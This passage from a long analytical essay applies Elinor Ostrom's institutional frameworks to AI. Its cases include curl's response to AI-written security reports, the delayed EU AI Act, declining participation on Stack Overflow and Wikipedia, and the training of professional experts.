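Stricter boundaries in open source have similar side effects, and newcomers bear most of them. Stenberg counted 43 people who had written code for curl's 8.22.0 release, 29 of them new. Under a vouching rule, those 29, about two-thirds of the contributors, would have needed someone's approval before contributing anything. Some would have got it, but others might not have bothered to ask. Projects also draw their future reviewers from today's newcomers, so a rule that saves reviewers' time this year could leave a project with fewer reviewers later.

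GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hurt first-time contributors most, so it leaves them optional. It plans to exempt people from the cap automatically if they have had a pull request merged before, have an old enough account or belong to an organization. These are sensible signs of trust, but a newcomer can't have a merged pull request. Cabunoc Mayes suggests sorting people after they arrive, by saving mentoring for contributors who come back. This lets anyone contribute, but reviewers still have to deal with everyone's first attempt.

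Brockmeier reports that another project represented at Stenberg's talk had seen a 600% increase in security reports without ever offering a bounty. Someone from the project asked what it could do, since it had no payment to withdraw. Stenberg answered that there were many options, but all of them made it harder to report anything.

### How well the checklist works

Going through the seven types makes it harder to overlook a missing rule. McGinnis similarly describes diagnosis as a search for missing institutions that might explain why existing ones work badly. But the checklist doesn't rank the gaps by importance. In January 2026 an analyst could have found gaps at curl under every heading, and the list would not have shown that ending the bounty would matter less than an improvement in AI tools, which wasn't a rule.

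Rules are also harder to sort than the table suggests. Ostrom and Crawford use choice and scope rules as catch-alls for actions and outcomes that fit nowhere else. They put entry fees under boundary rules, so a charge for reporting flaws could be a boundary rule or a payoff rule. For the month of July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports, a break its announcement called the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). That could be a boundary rule that removed everyone from the position of reporter, a choice rule that forbade an action, or an information rule that closed a channel. Ostrom's procedure points to an information rule, because the forbidden action was sending information. The label matters little in practice here, but it would matter to anyone counting how many rules of each type projects have.

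The checklist also has no heading for norms, and the July break shows how much they can matter. A good part of the burden on curl's maintainers had come from their feeling that they had to respond quickly to every possible threat. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that they felt relief within days and went back to parts of the code they had been neglecting. There were no emergencies, and only one person seems to have tried to report a flaw anyway, by private email. But by October the maintainers were overloaded again, and one of the 22 vulnerabilities they fixed that month was serious enough for them to bring the release forward. Someone had reported it in September, and a permanent ban on reports might have left it in place.

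Rules that software enforces also fit the seven types awkwardly. GitHub's cap makes it impossible to open more than the allowed number of requests. As with the forum filter, an analyst could call this a choice rule or a change in what is physically possible, and the definitions of the seven types don't determine which. Once the limit is reached, the cap also blocks urgent repairs unless a maintainer has provided for an exception in advance.

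Predicting problems is the hardest test of the checklist, since anyone can find a missing rule after the damage is done. An analyst could go through the seven parts of a situation and ask what would happen if each suddenly took no effort. An analyst who asked this about security reports in 2020 would have predicted trouble at curl. But the same method would also have led them to predict a flood of AI-written code there, because anyone could open a pull request. When tldraw shut out outside contributors for that reason in January 2026, curl had not yet seen the problem in its own pull requests.

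## Three levels of rule-making and the speed of AI

Ostrom distinguishes three levels of decision-making. At the operational level, people act under existing rules, as curl's maintainers did when they decided how long to spend on a report. At the collective-choice level, people make or change those rules, as the maintainers did when they stopped paying for reports. At the constitutional level, people decide who may make such rules and how. The table illustrates these levels with curl and with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit assessment.

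| Level | What people decide | At curl | In the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | What to do under the present rules | How long to spend on a report | Whether to sell or use an AI system |
| Collective-choice | What the operational rules are | Whether to pay for reports | Whether to amend the AI Act |
| Constitutional | Who makes those rules, and how | Who has a say in project policy | Whether Parliament and the Council must both approve a law |

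McGinnis adds a level beneath these three, made up of a culture's long-lasting ideas about which ways of making rules are legitimate. These ideas shift over time, but people can rarely change them on purpose. Many voters would presumably reject a law that a machine had passed, however well it was written.

The levels describe activities, so the same people can work at all of them. When a boss and an employee agree on a better way to do a task, they have moved to the collective-choice level, often without noticing. Ostrom saw no theoretical reason to stop at three levels, but found three enough for most practical purposes.

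Analysts hold the rules fixed while they study the actions beneath them, because otherwise they have no definite situation to analyze. The reviewing-pool model, for example, could predict the effect of a two-item quota only by assuming that the quota stayed the same. Stable rules also benefit the people in the situation. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which makes it easier for people to know what to expect of each other. A company, for instance, will spend a year preparing for a law only if it expects the law to remain in force.

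### Taking a dispute to another level

Ostrom's example of "level-shifting" is a groundwater pumper who tells another that their race to withdraw water will ruin the basin and suggests new rules. The pumpers may still decide to keep the old rules. McGinnis also applies the term to forum-shopping, in which people who feel poorly represented in one arena take the question to another.

Shifting levels was easy at curl because the people who reviewed reports also made the rules. Elsewhere it can take petitions, court hearings or legislation. People may then put up with a bad rule for years, or make and enforce their own rules outside the formal channels.

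Fast change makes shifting less worthwhile. Suppose a better rule would be worth *b* a month to someone, winning it costs *C*, adopting it takes *L* months, and the practice it governs lasts *T* months in all. Seeking the rule pays only if

*b*(*T* − *L*) > *C*

In an invented example, *b* is 10, *C* is 60 and *L* is 8. The rule brings in 280 if the practice lasts three years, which is far more than *C*, but only 40 if it lasts one year, so nobody seeks the rule. A series of short-lived practices could therefore do a lot of harm without any one of them being worth a rule. A rule broad enough to cover the next practice as well has a larger *T*, which is an argument for regulating uses or results instead of particular tools.

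### The AI Act and the pace of model releases

The table compares the Act's history with the release of new AI models. Most of the legal dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and from Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The annual counts come from Segreto's *The Release Clock* and cover flagship models from seven leading developers.

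| Period | EU rules | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| 2023 | In May, the Commission requests technical standards for high-risk systems | 8 flagships from March onward |
| 2024 | The Act becomes law | 12 flagships |
| 2025 | Standards bodies miss deadlines in April and August; in November, the Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules | 24 flagships |
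| January–June 2026 | Parliament and the Council approve the postponement | 23 flagships |
| July–October 2026 | The postponement takes effect on July 27; most other rules apply from August 2; the first standard appears in October | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, among others |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months late | |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply, 12 months late | |

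The seven developers released 47 flagships in the 18 months before the high-risk rules were originally due. The postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, which came six days before the original deadline. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the cloud company Vercel that put a model's half-life in use at six weeks. At that rate, less than 2% of the original traffic would still go to the same models after 250 days. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who probably switch sooner than a hospital or a bank would.

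The pace may rise further because companies are delegating AI development too. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* that, by Anthropic's figures, the share of AI research and development its Claude models can lead on their own rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Still, counting releases exaggerates the mismatch. Most new models are modest improvements, and the Act classifies many systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whichever model it runs on, so 47 new models don't each require a new rule.

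The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late standards and the late creation of national authorities, so the pace of AI was not the cause either, at least directly. The first standard appeared 41 months after the Commission requested it, slightly longer than the 39 months the Act took from proposal to publication, even though one would expect technical details to be settled faster than the statute above them.

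Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time and did not fix the AI Act's main fault, its excessive demands on high-risk systems.

### When practice changes before the rule arrives

A rule that takes too long to adopt may take effect after the practice it targets has stopped. Suppose curl had needed 250 days to adopt a rule against invented security flaws, starting in mid-January 2026. The rule would have taken effect in late September, about six months after good reports had begun to replace the junk. By then the maintainers needed help with a flood of accurate reports, and the rule wouldn't have provided it.

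Conversely, a harmful practice can spread before anyone has written a rule for it. The Act's first bans applied from February 2025, but none explicitly covered "nudifier" apps, which make fake intimate images of real people. According to the amending law, the spread of these apps created an urgent need for a ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026. Legislators were already amending the Act for other reasons, so they could add the ban without starting a separate law, which might have taken longer.

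Evidence also becomes outdated. The Commission's call for evidence on the amendment closed on October 14, 2025. According to Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), AI coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use in November 2025. The timing probably mattered little for this amendment, which was largely about deadlines and paperwork. But a rule on how closely programmers must supervise their agents would have been based on experience with tools that were about to improve sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that formal tests become outdated too, with models mastering within months tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

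Meanwhile, companies that move early can limit what a later rule covers. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to get stand-alone systems onto the market under this exemption. Rapid turnover in designs could bring many systems under the rules sooner, but the exemption also rewards a company for keeping an old system that it would otherwise have replaced with a safer one.

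### Why some rules should stay slow

Ostrom's account gives a good reason not to speed up all rule-making. Constitutional rules are supposed to change slowly, because people need to know whose decision will count. Throughout the dispute over the AI Act, companies and campaigners knew which bodies had to approve a postponement. If governments had also been changing the approval procedure every few months, nobody could have planned for the result.

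Many fast-changing practices also need no new rule. Invented reports at curl largely disappeared because the tools improved. Old rules already cover other practices, such as using AI to commit fraud. Even the postponed Act stayed mostly on schedule, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organizations against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

This reply works best for harms that fade on their own or that people can repair later. It does little for someone whose fake intimate images are already circulating, or for a profession that has stopped training reviewers. It also justifies slowness only at the deeper levels of rule-making. In Ostrom's scheme, operational rules can change from one day to the next, and curl's sometimes changed almost that fast. The EU took 250 days to change dates in an operational rule, even though it left its constitutional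 rules unchanged.

### Faster rules or slower operations

The Commission first proposed that a trigger set the start date for the high-risk rules. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than December 2, 2027. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted a trigger of this kind, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. Parliament's committees rejected the trigger because it created too much uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, and the final law kept only the latest possible start dates.

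The trigger might have made little difference. It would have brought the rules for stand-alone systems forward only if the Commission had confirmed before June 2, 2027 that the tools were ready, and by October 2026 only one standard existed. The trigger also wasn't fully automatic, because it depended on that confirmation.

The reviewing pool could use a numerical trigger, imposing its two-item quota whenever submissions exceed twice its capacity. But someone has to choose the number in advance, and people can game it, for example by flooding the pool to force a quota on everyone else. Test scores make poor triggers for rules about AI capabilities if models master the tests within months.

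Legislators can instead delegate detailed rules to a regulator. The amending law lets the Commission waive certain requirements where product-safety law already gives equal protection, without going back to Parliament for a new statute. But delegation leaves more decisions to people further from the voters, which may be why the same law confines this power to "non-essential elements" and takes some other powers away from the Commission. Delegation doesn't guarantee speed either, since the bodies that missed the standards deadlines were doing delegated work.

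A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless someone renews it. Curl's one-month break from vulnerability reports had an end date from the start, which made it easier to try something drastic. A law is harder to renew. If renewal took as long as the EU's postponement, legislators would have to begin about 16 months into a two-year law, with little experience of how it worked. Opponents could also end the law just by delaying the vote until it expired. A duty to review the rule, which the AI Act imposes for its list of bans, keeps the rule from expiring this way but may not lead to any changes.

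The remaining option is to slow the operations down. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the leading developers to racing drivers under a caution flag. The White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-wide body to test them. But there was no formal agreement to slow down, and the lull was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and by September 22 three companies had released four more models within two days, by 新智元's account. An enforced delay would give rule-makers more time, but it would also hold back useful models, including ones that fix faults in their predecessors, and let developers outside the enforcer's reach gain ground.

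### AI inside rule-making

So far, the people who make the rules have been separate from the AI systems they regulate. That separation is weakening, which would be a problem even if AI stopped improving.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations, and aimed to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that the rules only had to be good enough. The British government announced in May 2025 that its AI tool Consult had sorted the responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes that officials found. This agreement on the main themes is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Consult would pick up a rare response mentioning a problem nobody else has noticed. People can also use AI to write the responses,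 sometimes in overwhelming numbers.

Voters delegate too, and Ostrom counts elections among collective-choice situations. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers, using simulated voters with a wide range of views. In 56% of cases, the chatbots still put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. The authority did not test whether anyone followed the advice.

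These uses matter for Ostrom's levels because people rely on collective choice to correct what goes wrong in operations. Suppose a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly. Rule-makers might learn of the problem from public responses, officials' analysis or legislators' questions, and each check misses it 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If everyone involved relies on one AI model with a single blind spot, all three miss it in 20% of cases. Real cases would fall between these figures. The risk is greatest when the hiring tool also runs on that model, because the people checking the tool would then be relying on a model with the same fault.

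AI could also speed up rule-making, but perhaps not the part that causes the delay. The Commission had already drafted its postponement when the 250 days began. Negotiators took 169 days to reach a provisional agreement, and formal approval and publication took the other 81. AI might shorten the legal checking and translation. Shortening the negotiation would give people less time to object, and the Commission had already done without a separate impact assessment on the grounds that its changes were technical. AI may help more with the late standards, but companies and governments would still have to agree on what the standards require.

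*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* uses Ostrom's levels to divide work between people and agents. People keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks and answer for it to those affected, while agents choose how to carry out their tasks. This division fits a research group whose human directors set the limits for its agents. It is harder to apply to a ministry where an official signs a rule that an AI system drafted from an AI summary. The official has formal authority over the rule. One way to find out whether they also have it in practice is to ask them why a particular clause is there and what it would take to change it.

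## Ten variables that predict self-organization, applied to shared knowledge

Users of a resource self-organize when they put their own time and effort into making and enforcing rules for it, as curl's maintainers did. *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems* (Ostrom, 2009) links self-organization to ten variables drawn from research on fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems.

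AI delegation may also wear down an epistemic commons, meaning a shared stock of reliable knowledge together with the people and practices that produce and check it. Examples include Wikipedia, the programming site Stack Overflow, and a profession's expertise. Researchers have measured some effects of AI on all three, but applying the ten variables to them is only an illustration.

### Subsystems and tiers

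A protected park illustrates the SES framework's four subsystems. The resource system is the territory with its forests, wildlife and water. The resource units are the trees, animals and amounts of water. The users visit the park for food, recreation or business. The governance system consists of the organizations that manage the park and their rules. The subsystems affect each other and are all affected by the wider economy, politics and neighboring ecosystems.

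These four categories form the top tier. Ostrom listed 33 second-tier variables beneath them, such as the size of the resource system. Researchers can add a third tier to specify, for example, its area or number of species. Nobody has to study all 33 variables, but the common list lets someone who studies lakes compare results with someone who studies forests.

McGinnis and Ostrom (2014), in *Social-ecological system framework*, replaced "users" with "actors" because researchers studying infrastructure needed to include third parties who don't use it directly. The broader term also helps with shared knowledge, since it covers both an AI company that copies Wikipedia and someone who reads the resulting summary without visiting the site. The revision put action situations at the center of the framework. An irrigation system, for instance, needs at least two, one for maintaining the canals and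 another for distributing the water. The revision also added technology to the outside influences and allowed several resource systems in one analysis. McGinnis and Ostrom left open how far the framework applies beyond natural resources.

### When users organize

Ostrom argues that users will probably organize when most of them, and their leaders, expect the benefits of managing the resource to outweigh the drawbacks of better rules, including the time spent, lost short-term gains and the risk that others will cheat.

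The condition requires most users to benefit, so a rule can fail it even if the group gains overall. Suppose a new rule on a question-and-answer site would save each of 100 regular answerers 40 hours a year but take up 10, and save each of 900 occasional users one hour but take up two. Together they would gain 2,100 hours, but 90% of them would lose time, so the condition isn't met unless the answerers can act without the rest.

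Because perceived benefits and costs are hard to measure, Ostrom turned to ten second-tier variables that affect them and that field researchers had often linked to self-organization.

| Variable | Effect on self-organization | Reasons and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the resource system | Moderate size is best | Very large forests cost too much to mark out and monitor, and tiny ones yield too little; fishers who keep to one coastal zone organize more than those who roam the ocean |
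| Productivity | Most likely in the middle | Users see no need to plan ahead if the resource looks abundant or is already exhausted |
| Predictability | Helps | Users must be able to estimate what a rule would do; forests are more predictable than water, and some fisheries are nearly chaotic |
| Mobility of the units | Hinders | Wildlife and river water are harder to observe and manage than trees or lake water |
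| Number of users | Usually hinders | Large groups find it harder to meet and agree, but in India they were better able to supply the labor for monitoring extensive forests |
| Leadership | Helps | In 48 Indian irrigation systems, the presence of college graduates and influential elders strongly favored organization |
| Norms and trust | Help | People who trust each other spend less on reaching agreements and monitoring them |
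| Knowledge of the system | Helps | Easter Islanders may not have understood how slowly their resource regrew, and they destroyed it |
| Importance to users | Helps | In successful cases, users relied on the resource for much of their livelihood or valued it highly |
| Autonomy to make rules | Helps | Seri fishers in Mexico and forest users in Nepal could make and enforce some of their own rules |

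### Participation in Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow's users answer each other's programming questions for free and vote on the answers. They posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 but only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The annual number of questions fell 28% between 2020 and 2022, then 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

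Unfriendly moderation is a rival explanation. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as being closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But users had complained about moderation for years while the site still received more than 1.3 million questions annually. Unfriendly moderation probably made people readier to leave once they had somewhere else to ask. Techzine reports the company's objection that the number of questions is a poor measure. The count does not include reading, and the archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

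In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which questions disappeared. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics that people had already discussed at length, where AI had the most material to learn from.

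Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge persists is true only of its share of questions. If the same percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 23,000 a month in 2020 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

Losing easy questions may do little harm if the archive already contains the answers. New software has no such archive. An AI assistant may well solve a problem with the software by reading the documentation and running the code, but the solution stays in a private chat, where nobody else can find it, vote on it or correct it.

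Fewer people are answering questions as well. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counts 4,506 people who answered only before ChatGPT's release, 2,802 who answered both before and after, and 611 who answered only after. About one person started answering for every seven who stopped, which is a low replacement rate. Volunteer sites always have some turnover, and AI didn't necessarily cause each departure.

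Wikipedia has held up much better. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, estimates in its draft 2026–27 plan that the site has 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

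In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) explains that readers can become contributors by noticing a mistake in an article and clicking "edit". If 8% fewer people visited and the rest became editors at the same rate as before, Wikipedia would eventually have about 22,000 fewer editors. Lower readership can't be the whole problem, because page views fell 9% between 2016 and 2025, while new registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month to 202,000. Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and thinks younger people are losing interest in reading articles.

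Google's AI Overviews, which answer a query above the usual links, account for part of the lost traffic. Google gave them to all American users in May 2024 but didn't introduce them by default in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this difference in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. English visits fell about 5% more in both comparisons, or roughly 100 million fewer visits a month. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure.

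In the data behind that estimate, average search visits per article fell 16% in English and 11% in German, so AI Overviews explain only about a third of the English decline. The rest had other causes, perhaps including the time of year.

Questions have not declined on every site. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in requests for information on Reddit, a large discussion site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study in which commenting on Reddit increased after AI Overviews appeared, possibly because the overviews often link there. Whether AI reduces activity on a site may therefore depend partly on whether AI products send people back to it.

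### What takes the place of the fish

An analyst using the framework has to say what people take out of the resource. Reading an article on a knowledge site doesn't use it up, but the time of the people who write and check articles does run short, as contributors' time does at curl.

| Concept | Fishery | Volunteer knowledge site | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource system | Fishing ground and its stock | Archive and its contributors | Experts and the posts in which they train |
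| Resource unit | A fish | An hour of a contributor's time | An hour of an expert's time |
| Replacement | Young fish that survive | New contributors who stay | Juniors who become experts |
| Boundary | Edge of the fishing ground | Who may post or edit | License or hiring standard |

Even this translation breaks down at an important point. A fish stock can recover when people stop fishing, but people who stop visiting Wikipedia also stop noticing its mistakes. A limit on use, the standard remedy for overfishing, would make that problem worse. Maintaining an irrigation canal is a closer comparison, because the difficulty there is getting enough people to clear the silt. (Servers are an exception, since visits do use up their capacity. Pew Research Center reports more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots in 2025.)

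McGinnis and Ostrom suggest treating an indivisible resource as a single unit. This keeps the vocabulary consistent, but variables such as the number or mobility of units then describe little.

Boundaries are also hard to apply to shared knowledge. Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy the text, so volunteers can control who edits it but not who reuses it. Restricting access to the text would shut out readers too, a common complaint about paywalled scientific papers.

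### Professional expertise as a commons

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies commons theory to a profession's pool of deep expertise. A firm that replaces its junior staff with AI keeps all the savings. When it later needs an expert, perhaps to check the AI's work, it expects to hire one that another firm trained. If every firm does this, too few people train the next generation of experts.

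Lovett argues that firms trained juniors because they needed somebody to do routine work, never out of duty to the profession, and that the juniors learned from doing that work. In an invented example, employing and teaching a junior costs a firm 100. The junior does routine work worth 50 and becomes an expert worth 150, but the firm gets only 60 of that because the expert may leave. The firm therefore gains 10 by hiring the junior (50 + 60 − 100).

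Once AI can do the routine work for almost nothing, the firm loses 40 by hiring the junior. Training is still worthwhile overall, since it costs 100 and creates expertise worth 150. The firms could pay into a fund that covers the 40, but they would have to organize to do so.

A shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 10,000 experts, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for 25. Every year 400 retire and 400 new ones replace them. If firms cut junior hiring by 16% today, the number of experts stays the same for a decade. After that, only 336 qualify each year, and the total falls by 64 a year until it settles at 8,400. Lovett expects posts that firms cut from 2023 onward to affect the supply of experienced workers between 2030 and 2045.

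The commons label fits only loosely. A firm that hires an expert pays for that person's time and prevents other firms from using it, so the time is closer to a private good. Firms do share the benefit of a large pool to hire from. Lovett explains the undersupply with an existing idea from economics, that firms invest too little in skills that workers can take elsewhere. The argument doesn't depend on the word "commons", but Ostrom's variables help assess whether employers will do anything about the undersupply.

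A more serious uncertainty is how many experts people will need. Lovett assumes that AI will continue to require human checking in consequential work. If it doesn't, 8,400 experts may be plenty, and the main problem becomes what happens to the people who have lost their jobs. The need for human checking could differ between tasks. Software can test whether code runs correctly, but it is harder to test automatically whether a treatment suits a particular patient.

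### Evidence on young workers and lost skills

Lovett's main evidence on junior jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who used records from a payroll company that covers more than 25 million American workers. Their sample included 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In less exposed occupations, all age groups grew at similar rates.

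AI is a plausible cause, particularly since the declines were concentrated in occupations where it mostly automates work instead of assisting people. But higher interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic could also have contributed. When hiring stops, the youngest group shrinks first, because its members grow older and nobody replaces them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to each firm, which accounts for a company-wide hiring freeze but not one limited to software jobs.

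Lovett treats the 16% as positions that no longer exist, which these data don't establish. Lovett also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) that found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. That study weakens the case for a broad effect on jobs, but an average across all workers could hide a decline among the youngest.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who were already trained, at four Polish colonoscopy centers that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centers introduced the AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward.

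If the doctors had come to rely on the AI, they were missing growths they would once have found. But this was a before-and-after comparison of different patients, so changes in workload or in which patients were examined without AI could have contributed. We also can't tell from the result whether care was worse when the AI was on.

Experienced doctors losing a skill is a different problem from juniors never acquiring it. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2024), people performed better on a training task while they had AI help but had no significant advantage on a later test without it. This was a failure to gain from the AI rather than a loss of ability. In a study by Everett and colleagues (2025), diagnoses became more accurate when the clinicians stayed actively involved. Lovett concludes that the design of the work determines whether AI builds or erodes expertise, and presents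 the depletion of a whole profession as something predicted but not yet observed.

### The ten variables in both cases

| Variable | Volunteer knowledge site | Profession's expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Wikipedia is very large, but most editing happens within one language and topic | Most professions are large, but a medical specialty in one region may be manageable |
| Productivity | The archive looks abundant even if few people add to it | Experts who trained years ago hide a shortage of juniors |
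| Predictability | Low, because search and AI companies can redirect readers | Low, because nobody knows how many experts AI will leave work for |
| Mobility | High, since text is easy to copy and contributors can leave | High, since experts can change employers |
| Number of users | Very large, which helps with checking but makes agreement harder | Many employers in software, fewer in a local hospital market |
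| Leadership | Experienced administrators, but too few new ones | Strong associations in medicine, weaker ones in software |
| Norms and trust | Strong among regular editors, but people who read only AI summaries never learn them | Teaching is an established duty in medicine, less so in software |
| Knowledge | Edit histories and traffic data are public, but AI companies' reuse is hard to observe | Each firm knows its own staff, but hardly anyone tracks the whole pool |
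| Importance | High for regular editors, low for people who can ask an AI | High where mistakes can kill, lower where firms expect AI to replace experts |
| Autonomy | Volunteers make many of the site's rules but none of the AI companies' | Licensing bodies can require supervised practice, but software developers rarely need a license |

These judgments suggest that medicine is more likely than software to organize to defend its training posts. Lovett predicts something similar from a partly overlapping list of factors, including regulation, the danger of mistakes and the strength of professional associations.

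The time users have to respond matters as much as the resource's level of productivity. A forest might spend decades in the middle range, where its users can see scarcity but still have something worth saving. Stack Overflow may have passed through that range in two or three years. Its annual questions fell from 1.3 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, so people had little time to notice the trend, agree on its cause and try a remedy.

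Stack Overflow's volunteers did organize, but over AI-generated content rather than falling participation. The site banned such content soon after ChatGPT's release, and moderators went on strike until August 2023 over the company's policy on it. The number of questions halved the following year. A rule about what people may post can protect the quality of answers, but it can't keep people asking questions.

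Such a ban is also hard to enforce. Ostrom contrasts a rule against catching egg-bearing lobsters, whose eggs are on the outside, with the same rule for fish, whose eggs are inside. The lobster rule has helped sustain fisheries because anyone can check it. AI use in a text, like the eggs inside a fish, is hard to see, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement of Stack Overflow's ban was imperfect.

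### Why the variables can't simply be added up

Counting the favorable entries in the table wouldn't produce a forecast because, as Ostrom warned, the effect of any variable depends on the values of the others. Group size is one example.

Suppose *n* volunteers divide checking work of *M* hours equally, and each also spends *k* hours coordinating for every member of the group. The burden on each person is

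*M*/*n* + *kn*

The table uses *k* = 1.

| Checking work (*M*) | Hours each in a group of 10 | Hours each in a group of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 20 | 101 |
| 10,000 hours | 1,010 | 200 |

Small groups do better than large ones when there is little to check, but worse when there is a lot. If AI multiplies the plausible text that volunteers have to check, a site that once worked well with a few committed people may need many more, just as fewer newcomers are joining. If AI instead does most of the checking reliably, small groups regain their advantage. An analyst who recorded only the number of volunteers would miss both possibilities.

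Some effects may reverse when the resource is knowledge. Mobility makes wildlife hard to manage, but copying protects knowledge, since copies of Wikipedia's text would survive the loss of its servers. More readers also give an encyclopedia more potential editors, whereas more fishers usually put more pressure on the fish. Someone who assumed that both variables worked as they do in a fishery might damage the resource by restricting copying and discouraging readers.

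## AI as infrastructure in the robustness framework

Ostrom's ten variables mostly describe a resource and the people who use it. But farmers can't use a distant river without a canal, and somebody has to build the canal and keep it clear. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) covers the resource, its users, the infrastructure and the people who provide it, so that analysts can look for where such a system might fail.

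The robustness framework has four components. In an irrigation system, the resource is the water source and the resource users are the farmers. The public infrastructure is the canals, the rules for sharing water and the means of enforcing those rules. The infrastructure providers might be the council of a farmers' association or a government bureau. Users and providers can be the same people, as when farmers run their own canal, or entirely separate groups.

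### The links in an irrigation system

Six links connect the components, and two kinds of disturbance come from outside. The table adapts the article's list of links and adds a reservoir to illustrate Link 5.

| Link | In an irrigation system | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Resource and users | Farmers take water when their crops need it | There is too much water or too little |
| 2. Users and providers | Farmers elect the council, pay fees and check its work | Few farmers take part, or the council enriches itself |
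| 3. Providers and infrastructure | The council repairs the canals and enforces the rules | It neglects repairs, overbuilds or takes bribes |
| 4. Infrastructure and the amount of the resource | A canal brings more water to the fields | The canal doesn't work |
| 5. Infrastructure and how the resource responds to use | With a reservoir, heavy use in spring leaves less for summer | There are consequences nobody intended |
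| 6. Users and infrastructure | Farmers clear silt and watch for theft | Each farmer leaves the work to others |
| 7. Outside forces on the resource and infrastructure | A flood or earthquake strikes | It destroys the canal or the water source |
| 8. Outside forces on users and providers | Prices, regulation or the population change | Demand surges, people leave or conflicts start |

Anderies and colleagues argue that researchers had often ignored Link 2, and they use Taiwan to show why it matters. Farmers there paid fees to 17 irrigation associations, which maintained the local canals. In 1993 the government agreed to pay these fees for the farmers. Farmers then became less willing to volunteer or monitor the canals, maintenance fell sharply and the cost of water rose. The government changed Link 2 to help the farmers, but Links 3 and 6 weakened as well.

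The end of the fees may not explain all of that decline, since farming was also becoming less important to Taiwan's economy. In Himachal Pradesh, India, some farmer-run irrigation systems collapsed after farmers found other income, because maintaining the canals was no longer worth the work.

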